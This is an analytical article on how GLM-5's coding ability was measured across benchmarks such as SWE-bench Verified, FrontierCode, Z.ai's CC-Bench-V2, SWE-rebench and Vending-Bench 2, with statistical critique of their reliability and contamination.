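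In τ²-Bench, another language model plays the customer, and it sometimes ended the conversation too early, so the agent failed through no fault of its own. Z.ai rewrote the customer's instructions for the shop and telephone-company tasks. It calls this a "small prompt adjustment", but the new shop instructions are more than a page long. For instance, they tell the customer to repeat the original request when the agent offers a list of options, and not to leave until the agent has done everything. Z.ai also corrected the airline tasks with fixes Anthropic had proposed. These changes probably make the test more accurate, but they could also account for a difference of two or three points between models if some scores come from the old instructions.

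MCP-Atlas is the best-controlled comparison of the group. Z.ai ran all the models itself on the same 500 public tasks and extended the time limit from four minutes to ten so that slow servers wouldn't cause failures. GLM-5 beat Opus 4.5 by 2.6 points, or 13 tasks, and came within a point of GPT-5.2.

The main table left out the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which favoured GLM-5 somewhat. Z.ai did include Opus 4.6 in a smaller table of results from SWE-rebench, an outside test. The omission matters little for SWE-bench Verified, because Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% in the basic harness, slightly below Opus 4.5. It may matter more for the other tests.

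### Why SWE-bench Verified no longer counts for much

Six days after Z.ai published its technical report, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models that had seen the answers.

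OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one issue is about making a program take account of Python's type hints. Its tests load a function called "get_annotation", which the issue doesn't mention, so a model that gives its function another name fails. In about a fifth of the 138, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

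The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and GLM-5 scored 77.8%, so the best models had few fair problems left to solve. This may be why the record had risen by only six points in the previous six months.

Some models pass the faulty tests anyway, and OpenAI suspects they rely on memorized information. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the project involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

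OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the developer's fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Opus 4.5 also quoted a code comment word for word.

OpenAI did not test GLM-5, but Z.ai trained the model on about 10 million pairs of issues and fixes from GitHub, which also hosts the benchmark's 12 projects. The training data may well have included some of the answers, and the same could be true of GLM-4.7. The four-point gain between them is therefore poor evidence of how much GLM-5 improved at repairing programs, and the real improvement could be larger or smaller.

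Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. It had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors, lower than OpenAI's count. It also reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded its harness, environments and token limits without changing the models.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. *GLM-5.1 Excels in Long-Horizon Agentic Coding*, ccm-design-engineer's summary of a later release, lists scores on this test of 55.1% for GLM-5 and 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are probably Z.ai's own figures. They place GLM-5 close to a newer American model, but without a score for GLM-4.7 they don't show how much GLM-5 improved on it.

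Terminal-Bench 2 has also become too easy. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) compared seven models, which scored between 81% and 93% on the slightly revised Terminal-Bench 2.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, the same models scored between 8% and 58%. GLM-5's 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2 was a good result in February, but the best models had nearly solved the test seven months later.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

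A change can pass every test and still duplicate an existing function, alter unrelated files, or confuse the next person who works on the code. SWE-bench doesn't test for these faults. In Osmani's version of agentic engineering, the engineer's review is meant to catch them.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 150 coding tasks. They work at Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They also listed the requirements they would look for in a solution. Some are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that didn't meet them. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the requirements it meets.

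One task is to write a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function correctly, but for multi-line warnings it sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through the function. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of a multi-line warning will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

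FrontierCode also checks the agent's own tests by running them on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes before the repair doesn't detect the fault. Other checks limit how many files and lines the agent may change. A language model judges style and readability, which makes that part of the score less objective than a unit test.

Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks in June 2026, at 34.3%. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 16%. Four months earlier, Z.ai's table for SWE-bench Verified had shown their predecessors only four points apart, at 80.9% and 76.8%. The models had changed in the meantime, but the wider gap suggests that SWE-bench Verified understated the lead of the best closed models over open ones. GLM-5's three-point gap to Opus 4.5 may also understate the difference between them.

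Cognition made the test harder in October with FrontierCode 2.0. The reference solutions change 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a request describes a fault in one part of the program, the agent should also repair the same fault elsewhere. In the online shop, an agent that stopped customers from being charged twice but left the same fault in refunds would fail. This thoroughness is closer to the judgement that Z.ai's one-sentence requests require, although the tasks still involve changing an existing project rather than building a new one.

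Cognition's comparison on FrontierCode 2.0 doesn't include any GLM models. Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 4.5, leads it with 45.5%. Some GLM scores are available for version 1.1 in LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, which copied them from Cognition's data on 5 October. GLM-5.3 scored 40.1 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash scored 31.8, compared with 54.6 for Opus 5.5. GLM-5, by then three versions old, isn't listed.

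GLM-5.3 would probably do much worse on version 2.0. Two other Chinese models that scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on version 1.1 lost more than half their scores on version 2.0. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 43.9% to 19.3%. A similar fall would put GLM-5.3 below 20%. Opus 5.5 lost only nine points. Cognition doesn't seem to have designed the new tasks to favour its own competing model, SWE-2, which fell just as steeply as the Chinese models, from 50.0% to 23.9%.

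## Z.ai's own test of complete projects

FrontierCode, like SWE-bench, tests changes to existing programs, whereas Z.ai claims that GLM-5 can build whole ones. Its main evidence is CC-Bench-V2, Z.ai's internal test suite. People labelled results in an earlier version, but scoring is now fully automatic. Unit tests score some of the work, and an AI agent scores the rest by trying out the finished program.

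The suite has four parts. In the frontend part, the model builds 220 small web applications from written descriptions. In the backend part, it makes 85 changes to existing server software. Repository exploration tests whether the model can find the right file in a very large project, and the chained tasks require a series of changes that build on one another. Only the frontend tasks produce a new program, and they average about four requirements each. No part of the suite seems to combine a website with the server and database behind it, which even a small online shop would need.

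### From a task to a verdict

The *GLM-5* report gives one frontend task in full. The model has to build an online drawing tool in React with a white canvas, a brush and an eraser. Buttons on the left set the brush's colour and thickness and the eraser's size. The user drags the mouse to draw or erase, then clicks "Save" to store the picture on their computer.

Senior frontend developers designed the tasks, which include business systems, games, charts and forms. For 113 of them, the model uses plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, which a browser can run directly. Another 58 use React and 49 use Vue, two popular systems for building web pages from reusable components. React and Vue projects normally need a build step, in which other programs fetch the code the project depends on and convert everything into files a browser can run.

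Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, drafted a checklist for each task, and the developers corrected it over several rounds. The drawing tool's checklist has three items:

- The user can choose the brush's colour and thickness, and can draw by dragging.
- The user can choose the eraser's size, and can erase by dragging.
- Clicking "Save" stores the picture on the user's computer.

When the model finishes, the test software puts the project in a container and tries to build it. If the build works, a judge tests the project. The judge is also Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in Claude Code with Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. For the drawing tool, it might choose a thick red brush, drag the mouse across the canvas and take a screenshot to check whether a thick red line appeared. It can also read the source code and the terminal output. It then passes or fails each item.

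Suppose the tool draws and saves correctly, but the eraser stays the same size whichever button the user clicks. The judge would give the model credit for two of the three requirements, but the project wouldn't count as completed.

The checklist doesn't cover how the model organised the code. A drawing tool that works but is impossible to maintain could get full marks, so the frontend score can't replace the kind of review that Osmani and FrontierCode's maintainers have in mind.

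### Projects that start, and projects that do everything

Z.ai reports three measures for frontend work. "Build success" is the share of projects that start up and run. "Requirements met" is the share of all checklist items that pass. "Projects completed" is the share of projects in which every item passes. The table lists these percentages, those for the other three parts of the suite, and the gains calculated from them.

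| Test | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-5's gain over GLM-4.7, points | Relative gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build success, React | 65.0 | 100 | 95.0 | 35.0 | 54% |
| Build success, Vue | 70.0 | 100 | 100 | 30.0 | 43% |
| Build success, Svelte | 60.0 | 100 | 90.0 | 40.0 | 67% |
| Build success, Next.js | 70.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 25.0 | 36% |
| Requirements met, HTML | 64.9 | 76.3 | 82.2 | 11.4 | 18% |
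| Requirements met, React | 49.4 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 21.6 | 44% |
| Requirements met, Vue | 53.8 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 23.3 | 43% |
| Projects completed, HTML | 35.4 | 38.9 | 52.2 | 3.5 | 10% |
| Projects completed, React | 17.2 | 34.6 | 39.7 | 17.4 | 101% |
| Projects completed, Vue | 24.5 | 32.7 | 46.9 | 8.2 | 33% |
| Backend tasks | 19.6 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 6.2 | 32% |
| Repository exploration | 47.8 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 17.8 | 37% |
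| Chained tasks | 43.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 9.3 | 22% |

GLM-5's projects nearly always start. With HTML, React and Vue weighted equally, GLM-5 meets 75% of requirements, about the same as Opus 4.5's 76%. But it completes only 35% of projects, compared with 46% for Opus 4.5 and 26% for GLM-4.7. That works out to about 80 of the 220 projects for GLM-5, 105 for Opus 4.5 and 62 for GLM-4.7.

GLM-5 can match Opus 4.5 on requirements and still complete far fewer projects because the requirements it misses are spread across more projects. In Vue, GLM-5 missed about 48 of the 210 requirements, which left 33 projects incomplete, while Opus 4.5 missed 54 and left 26 incomplete. GLM-5's typical unfinished Vue project therefore lacked only one or two requirements. The same pattern explains the small gain in HTML, where GLM-5 met 56 more requirements than GLM-4.7 but completed only four more projects.

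How much this matters depends on who is using the model. An engineer who checks the result could probably fix a broken eraser in a few minutes, so a nearly finished project is still very useful. Someone who types one sentence and expects a complete product may not notice the fault until it causes trouble. Completed projects are the more relevant measure under Z.ai's own definition of agentic engineering.

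The build results suggest another explanation for much of the improvement since GLM-4.7. In React and Vue, GLM-5 may have gained mostly by producing code that runs, with little change in how well the running projects worked. About a third of GLM-4.7's projects didn't start, and a project that doesn't start presumably fails every item on its checklist. If GLM-4.7's 65% build rate in React also applied to the 58 React tasks, it would have met about 76% of the requirements in the projects that started. GLM-5 met 71%, with every project starting. The same calculation for Vue gives 77% for both models.

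This is only a rough estimate. The build rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests as few as 20 projects per framework, and the rates also cover Svelte and Next.js, which aren't among the 220 tasks. The projects that GLM-4.7 built were probably also the easier ones. On the HTML tasks, which don't need a build step, GLM-5 met 76% of the requirements and GLM-4.7 met 65%, so GLM-5 did get somewhat better at the features themselves.

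Reliable builds are still an advance for an agent. A failed build produces an error message, which an agent that runs its own code can read and use to fix the problem. A button that does nothing usually produces no error, so the agent has to test the button to find the fault.

### How 75% became "end-to-end correctness"

The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* reports that the model achieved "74.8% end-to-end correctness" on CC-Bench-V2. This figure is exactly the average of GLM-5's three scores for requirements met, (76.3 + 71.0 + 77.1) ÷ 3, though a reader would naturally take it to be the share of projects that worked from start to finish. The corresponding average for completed projects is 35.4%, less than half as high.

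Z.ai's wording may have contributed to the mistake. The *GLM-5* report describes the judge's general role as validating "end-to-end correctness", which could refer to either measure. It discusses the results more clearly, acknowledging that GLM-5 still finishes fewer whole tasks than Opus 4.5.

The article's other figure, the 26% improvement on frontend tasks, is hard to derive from the table. The average share of requirements met rose 18.8 percentage points, a relative increase of 34%, and the total number of completed projects rose 29%. The 26% may come from a different average or an earlier version of the results.

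### Backend tasks with no partial credit

For the backend tasks, an agent has to change real open-source software, such as a database engine, a search engine or a web framework. The tasks include adding features, fixing bugs, repairing things that used to work, and improving speed. The software is written in Python, Go, C++, Rust, Java and TypeScript. Each task runs in a container that reproduces the project's normal build environment.

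People wrote 5 to 10 tests for every task, and the model must pass all of them to solve it. An agent that adds a feature correctly but mishandles an empty input gets zero, the same as one that does nothing. This strictness partly explains why even Opus 4.5 solved only 26.9% of tasks. A small increase in the chance of passing each test could also raise the score a lot. For example, if every task had seven tests and a model passed each one independently with a probability of 80%, it would solve 21% of tasks. At 85%, it would solve 32%.

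GLM-5's score of 25.8% is practically equal to Opus 4.5's, with a gap of about one task, and it leads GLM-4.7 by about five tasks. The scores are probably averages over several runs, because 19.6% of 85 tasks is 16.7, which is not a whole number.

### Finding one file among tens of thousands

An agent has to find the relevant code before it can repair it. For the repository exploration test, Z.ai chose popular GitHub projects with tens of thousands of files and wrote questions as an ordinary user would, without naming files or functions. In one example, a user complains that the lips in a generated video don't match the speech. The agent has to work out that this depends on certain settings in the video generation code, then find the file that contains them.

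Z.ai deliberately chose files that are hard to find. They are at least three folders deep, have uninformative names and do something no other file in the project does. A simple search for "lip" or "speech" should fail, so the agent has to narrow the possibilities by reasoning about how the project is organised.

GLM-5 found the right file 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for Opus 4.5 and 47.8% for GLM-4.7. Z.ai attributes this to training on records of agents using tools, which is plausible because that training gave GLM-5 a lot of practice at searching.

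A question counts as solved if the agent reads the target file at any point, even if it doesn't recognise that it is the right file or explain the fault. A model could therefore do well by opening a great many files without understanding them. Z.ai doesn't give the number of questions, so it isn't possible to tell whether GLM-5's 1.1-point lead over Opus 4.5 is more than chance.

### Chains of dependent changes

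The chained tasks are the closest of the four parts to what Z.ai means by long-horizon work. Each chain comes from a pull request that a project accepted. Z.ai chose pull requests that contain tests and have a simple history of 3 to 15 commits, the separate changes a developer saved while working. A language model rated how closely each commit related to the next, and an algorithm used the ratings to group the commits into coherent tasks while keeping them in order.

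Each task's changes then fall into three groups. The agent has to write the core code. Configuration and supporting files go into the project automatically, and Z.ai keeps the tests for scoring. A language model writes the task's description from the original changes and the developer's notes. Z.ai also applies the developer's code to the whole chain to make sure a correct solution passes.

The agent starts from the original project and works through the tasks in order, building each one on its own earlier code rather than the developer's. To score a task, Z.ai runs the tests for that task and every earlier task, along with the rest of the project's tests. A fault in an early task can therefore make later ones fail too.

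In a chain for the online shop, the agent might have to accept discount codes, then print receipts that show the full price and the discount, and then handle refunds. Suppose it completes the first task by storing only the reduced price, and the tests pass. For the receipts, it has to reconstruct the full price from the reduced one, and rounding makes some receipts wrong by a penny, so the receipt tests fail. The third task also fails, even if the refund code is perfect, because Z.ai runs the receipt tests again.

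A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose every chain has four tasks, the agent never repairs an earlier fault, and it has a fixed chance of completing each new task correctly. If that chance is p, the first task passes with probability p, the second with p², the third with p³ and the fourth with p⁴. The values of p below are chosen to give averages close to the real scores:

| Model with a similar score | Chance of getting each new task right | Task 1 passes | Task 2 passes | Task 3 passes | Task 4 passes | Average |
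|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 69% | 48% | 33% | 23% | 43% |
| GLM-5 | 76% | 76% | 58% | 44% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 82% | 67% | 55% | 45% | 62% |

A 6-point difference in the chance of getting a new task right becomes 9 points in the average and 12 points by the fourth task. In a chain of ten tasks, the model with an 82% chance would complete all of them 14% of the time, and the one with a 76% chance 6% of the time. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, because the real chains vary in length and their tasks vary in difficulty.

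The calculation also leaves out repairs. If the model with a 76% chance could fix a broken project a quarter of the time while working on the next task, its average would rise from 53% to 63%, slightly above Opus 4.5's real score. So Opus 4.5 may lead because it makes fewer mistakes, repairs more of them, or both. Z.ai says its model needs to improve in both "long-context consistency" and self-correction.

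This explains how GLM-5 can match Opus 4.5 at finding files but trail it by 9.3 points on chains. Opening the wrong file in a search wastes some time but leaves the project unchanged, and the next question starts fresh. In a chain, the agent has to keep working with the code it has already written. GLM-5 tends to leave one or two requirements unmet, as the frontend results show, and that would be especially damaging here.

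GLM-5 closed exactly half of GLM-4.7's gap to Opus 4.5 on chained tasks. Z.ai's press release, *GLM-5 Launch Signals a New Era in AI*, claims more than this result supports when it describes GLM-5 as approaching Opus 4.5 in practical programming, "particularly in complex system design and long-horizon tasks". Two days later, the technical report called the remaining gap on the chained tasks "significant".

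The 52.3% is also the share of individual tasks that pass, not of complete chains. Z.ai doesn't report how often a model completes a whole chain, which would test more directly whether it can finish a long project.

### Did GLM-5 improve by "over 20%"?

Z.ai's main descriptions of CC-Bench-V2 don't give a percentage for the overall improvement. Its repository, *GLM-5*, and the technical report both state that the model "significantly outperforms GLM-4.7" on the suite. An article on an AI news site, also titled *GLM-5*, summarises a similar claim from Z.ai's documentation without a number. The press release doesn't mention the suite. The technical report's "about 20%" is an average over eight public benchmarks, not these projects.

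A claim that GLM-5 improved by "over 20%" on CC-Bench-V2 would still be mostly true as a statement about relative gains. Eleven of the 13 results in the table rose by more than 20%, all except the two for HTML. The gain on chained tasks was only just above that level, at 22%.

The claim would be misleading if it referred to percentage points, because only six results rose by more than 20 points. Four of them are build rates, and the other two are requirements met in React and Vue, which probably depend heavily on the build rates. Among the scores for completed projects, backend tasks and chained tasks, the largest gain was 17.4 points, for completed React projects.

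In relative terms the React score doubled, from about 10 of the 58 projects to about 20, but GLM-5 still left 38 unfinished.

Some of these gains could easily be luck, because the tests are small. The standard error of a success rate p over n tasks is roughly:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

GLM-5's score of 25.8% on 85 backend tasks has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, and GLM-4.7's score has one of 4.3 points. The difference between the two scores therefore has a standard error of 6.4 points. The measured gain of 6.2 points is about one standard error, so a different set of 85 tasks might well have shown no gain.

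The HTML gain is even less certain. With 113 tasks, each model's score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the 3.5-point gain has a standard error of 6.4. The gain in completed React projects is stronger evidence because it is slightly more than twice its standard error of 8 points. Across all 220 frontend projects, GLM-5 gained about 8 points, with a standard error of 4.4, and trailed Opus 4.5 by 11 points, with a standard error of 4.7.

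These estimates treat the two models' results as independent, but both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably give smaller errors. GLM-5's improvement on all 13 results is further evidence that it is better than GLM-4.7 at this kind of work. That conclusion is fairly certain, but the size of the improvement on any one part of the suite is not.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge

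The frontend scores depend on how reliable the judge is. Z.ai had experts score 130 checklist items independently, and the judge agreed with them on 94%. With a sample this size, the true agreement rate is probably between 88% and 97%. Most disagreements were about whether something looked good, which experts might also disagree about among themselves.

An error rate of 6% is low for a single requirement, but errors add up over a whole project. If the judge's errors were spread at random, a project with four requirements would have a 22% chance of at least one wrong verdict. One requirement wrongly marked as failed makes a finished project count as incomplete, and one wrongly marked as passed can make an unfinished project count as complete. Z.ai doesn't report whether the judge tends to be too strict or too lenient, so the true share of completed projects could be higher or lower than the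 published one.

The 94% may also somewhat overstate the judge's reliability. While building the test, Z.ai compared the judge's verdicts with those of experts and corrected the tasks or checklists wherever the verdicts differed. If the 130 items came from the corrected set, they were easier to judge than new tasks would be.

Z.ai also ranked eight models by the judge's scores and by the experts' scores, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.857. This measures how similar two orderings are, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It doesn't mean that the judge was right 85.7% of the time. With eight models, the formula is:

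ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (8 × 63)

Here d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. A correlation of 0.857 means that the squared differences add up to 12. This would happen, for example, if the judge put one model three places too high and three others one place too low (9 + 1 + 1 + 1). The judge can therefore tell strong models from weak ones, but it may well put two similar models in the wrong order. Eight models is also a small sample, so the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.4.

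Claude Sonnet 4.5 both drafted the checklists and judged the results, which is a weakness. If it missed part of a description while drafting, the checklist had no item to make it check that part when judging. The developers who edited the checklists were the main protection against this.

Anthropic makes both Sonnet 4.5, the judge, and Opus 4.5, so if the judge favours code in a familiar style, the bias would probably help Opus 4.5 and hurt GLM-5. Anthropic also makes Claude Code, one of the harnesses Z.ai used to automate the suite. There is no sign that Z.ai chose a judge to suit its model.

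The judge has less influence on the other parts. Human-written tests determine the backend results, and the score on a repository question depends only on which files the agent opened. The chained tasks use both tests and an AI judge, but Z.ai compared AI judging with experts only on the frontend work.

### A test that only Z.ai has run

Z.ai calls CC-Bench-V2 internal, and the drawing tool is the only complete frontend task in its technical report. Outsiders can't check the other 219, look for faulty tests as OpenAI did in SWE-bench Verified, or run a new model on the same tasks. The tracking site LLM Stats lists only one model on its page *CC-Bench-V2 Frontend*, another Z.ai model called GLM-5V-Turbo, which scored 68.4%. There is no sign that anyone outside the company has repeated the test.

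Because the test is private, other companies can't train their models on its answers. GLM-5 may still have seen some of the solutions, because the chains come from public pull requests, the same kind of material as the 10 million pairs of problems and fixes in its training data. Z.ai also removed frontend tasks that were too easy for the best coding agents, which makes every model's score lower than it would be on ordinary work. It doesn't specify which agents it used to decide.

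Still, Z.ai published results in which GLM-5 left nearly two thirds of the web projects unfinished and clearly trailed Opus 4.5 on the longest tasks. If Z.ai had shaped the test to flatter its model, the results would probably have been better. Z.ai also describes how it made the chains in enough detail for another group to build a similar test from newer pull requests.

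## Tests run by outside organisations

CC-Bench-V2 is private, but several outside organisations have tested GLM-5 on tasks that Z.ai did not help write. GLM-5 did better than GLM-4.7 in most of these tests, but the margin varied widely. It scored one to four percentage points higher on newly collected bugs, and it ended a year of running a simulated business with almost twice as much money as GLM-4.7.

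### New bugs every month

*SWE-rebench*, from the cloud computing company Nebius, describes a benchmark with the same kind of task as SWE-benchVerified. The benchmark regularly collects new tasks from live open-source projects so that models won't have seen the answers. Nebius runs every model in one standard harness, so GLM-5 doesn't get the tailored prompt that Z.ai used on SWE-bench Verified.

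Each model attempts every task five times. The main score is the average share of tasks solved per attempt, and Pass@5 is the share solved at least once in five attempts. The table gives both as percentages for two monthly rounds, with the standard error after each main score. The January figures are in Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5*, and the February figures are on the SWE-rebench website.

| Model | January score | January Pass@5 | February score | February Pass@5 |
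|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5 | 42.1 ± 1.21 | 50.0 | 62.8 ± 0.86 | 70.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3 ± 2.12 | 56.3 | 58.7 ± 0.74 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 ± 1.69 | 60.4 | 60.0 ± 0.71 | 69.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 ± 1.21 | 50.0 | 58.5 ± 0.66 | 70.2 |

The January round had 48 tasks, according to the news site AI-Radar, so each model made 240 attempts. The scores work out to 101 successes for GLM-5 and 99 for GLM-4.7. The standard error of the difference is √(1.21² + 2.12²), or about 2.4 percentage points, which is about three times GLM-5's measured gain of 0.8 points. So the January round showed no measurable improvement. GLM-4.7 solved more tasks at least once, 27 compared with 24 for GLM-5.

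Z.ai concluded from the January round that GLM-5 "can effectively generalize to new SWE [software engineering] problems". The result supports this, since GLM-5 came within 1.7 points of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 43.8%. But GLM-4.7 generalised just as well, which the report doesn't discuss. Z.ai's table also leaves out Kimi K2 Thinking, the best open model that month at 43.8%. It includes Kimi K2.5, which did much worse, so a reader could easily think that GLM-5 was the best open model.

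The January tasks slightly favoured GLM-5 because they were newer than GLM-4.7 but older than GLM-5, which Z.ai released on 11 February. SWE-rebench marks a score as potentially contaminated if the model came out after some of the tasks. Z.ai had probably finished most of GLM-5's training by January, so few of the answers can have been in the training data. Any that were would have helped GLM-5 and not GLM-4.7, which makes GLM-5's lack of improvement harder to dismiss.

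The January results are reassuring in one respect for Z.ai, which trained GLM-5 on many fixes from GitHub. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.5 by 3.1 points and GLM-4.7 trailed it by 7.1. On the new tasks, the gaps were only 1.7 and 2.5 points. If Z.ai's models had relied on memorised answers more than Opus 4.5 did, the gaps should have grown when those answers were no longer available, though 48 tasks are too few to settle the matter.

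### A clearer gain in February

GLM-5 did better in the February round, which had 57 problems from 46 projects. It came third, 2.5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, and beat GLM-4.7 by 4.1 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, so the gain is much larger than the variation between runs.

Both GLM models solved 40 of the 57 problems at least once, but GLM-5 was more reliable. It succeeded in about 90% of its attempts at the problems it could solve, compared with about 84% for GLM-4.7, and solved 30 problems in all five attempts. For someone who asks for a repair once and expects it to work, reliability matters more than succeeding in one attempt out of five.

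The standard errors cover only the variation between runs on the same problems, and a different set of 57 problems might give a different result. GLM-5 succeeded about 12 more times than GLM-4.7 out of 285 attempts, a difference that could have come from as few as three problems.

All four models in the table scored 13 to 21 points higher in February than in January, partly because SWE-rebench had changed its method. It removed worked examples from the prompt and dropped a limit of 80 steps per attempt. For some tasks, it also began to give models the names of functions that the tests call, which prevents the kind of unfair failure OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified. GLM-5's rise from 42.1% to 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that the model improved between the two rounds.

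Chance seems at least as likely as the 80-step limit to explain why GLM-5 showed no gain in January. SWE-rebench had found earlier that GLM-4.6 reached the limit about twice as often as GLM-4.5. But GLM-5 probably wasn't running out of steps, because it used the fewest tokens per problem of any open model in January.

Across the two rounds, GLM-5 succeeded in about 280 of 525 attempts (53%) and GLM-4.7 in about 266 (51%). This is a relative gain of 5%, the same as on SWE-bench Verified. Combining rounds with different rules is crude, but both sets of new problems and the old set point to a small improvement at repairing programs, well below 20%.

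This small gain came at about twice the price. In February, GLM-5 cost $0.76 per problem, compared with $0.37 for GLM-4.7, although GLM-5 used 12% fewer tokens. Opus 4.6 cost $1.12. Someone who mainly wanted routine bugs fixed could reasonably have stayed with GLM-4.7.

GLM-5.1 scored 62.7% on the same February problems, almost the same as GLM-5. Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks* reports 62.9% for GLM-5.2 in a later round, the highest score among the models tested. That round added Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript to Python, so GLM-5.2 may still be better than the earlier models despite its nearly identical score.

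### The same harness on SWE-bench Verified

GLM-5 scored 72.8% on the SWE-bench leaderboard that uses the same basic harness for every model, according to Willison. That is five points lower than in Z.ai's own test, but Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 dropped by similar amounts (4.1 and 5.4 points). GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.5 by 3.1 points in Z.ai's table and by 4.0 in the common harness. Z.ai's tailored prompt may have helped GLM-5, but it doesn't seem to have made the comparison unfair.

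Most of these repairs are short. Vals AI, a company that tests models, classifies 194 of the 500 problems as taking under 15 minutes, 261 as taking between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three as taking more than four hours. A model could become much better at day-long projects and gain almost nothing on this benchmark, so the small improvement here doesn't refute Z.ai's claim about long tasks.

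### Artificial Analysis and the wider index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines ten tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. GLM-5 scored 50, up from 42 for GLM-4.7. According to the *GLM-5* report, GLM-5 was the first open model to reach 50, and the Hugging Face article *GLM-5* also ranks it first among open models at launch.

The rise from 42 to 50 is a gain of 19%, close to Z.ai's "about 20%". The two figures are only partly independent, because the index and Z.ai's eight tests both include Humanity's Last Exam and versions of Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench. Only two of the index's ten tests, Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode, are mainly about programming. The others test skills such as answering science questions, following instructions and reasoning over long texts.

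Z.ai attributes the eight-point rise to better agent work and to improvements in "knowledge/hallucination". Hallucinations are made-up answers presented as fact. AA-Omniscience, one of the ten tests, penalises them, so a model can score higher by declining to answer than by making something up. Z.ai doesn't say how much of the rise came from agent work and how much from factual accuracy.

Fewer made-up answers would help a programming agent. If the agent invents a function, the program usually crashes and reveals the mistake, but if it invents a rule about how a payment company handles refunds, there may be no error. Still, a test of factual questions can't measure how often GLM-5 makes things up while it works on code.

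The index also includes GDPval-AA, in which agents do economically valuable tasks. Artificial Analysis compares the results in pairs and turns the outcomes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On 15 February, GLM-5 had a rating of 1,409 and GLM-4.7 had 1,198. The standard formula converts the 211-point difference into an expected win rate:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−211 ÷ 400)) = 0.77

Based on their ratings, GLM-5 should win about 77% of comparisons with GLM-4.7. GLM-5's rating was nine points above Opus 4.5's, which gives an expected win rate of 51%. This gap provides almost no support for Z.ai's statement that GLM-5 performs better than Opus 4.5 on this test. GPT-5.2 had a rating of 1,462, and GLM-5 should win about 42% of comparisons with it.

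GLM-5 can win 77% of comparisons on GDPval-AA and gain only a few points on SWE-rebench because the two tests measure success differently. GDPval-AA compares models' work, so a model whose reports are slightly better nearly every time wins nearly every comparison, even if a client would accept both reports. SWE-rebench uses software tests that pass or fail, so a slightly better repair counts the same as an ordinary one. GDPval-AA is good evidence that people who want documents and other finished work should prefer GLM-5, but its win rate doesn't measure the share of tasks GLM-5 solves.

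### A year with a vending machine

Z.ai makes its strongest claims for GLM-5 on long tasks, and its best-known outside evidence for them is Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of running a vending machine business. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is the money in its bank account after a year. It searches the web for suppliers, orders by email, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

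Andon Labs made this version harder than the original Vending-Bench. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or deliver something other than what they offered, and even the honest ones try to charge as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

Early decisions can matter months later. Suppose an agent finds a cheap supplier of drinks in March and stops looking for others. If that supplier closes in July, the machine stands empty in hot weather while the agent looks for another. An agent that had noted a second supplier's address could order the same day.

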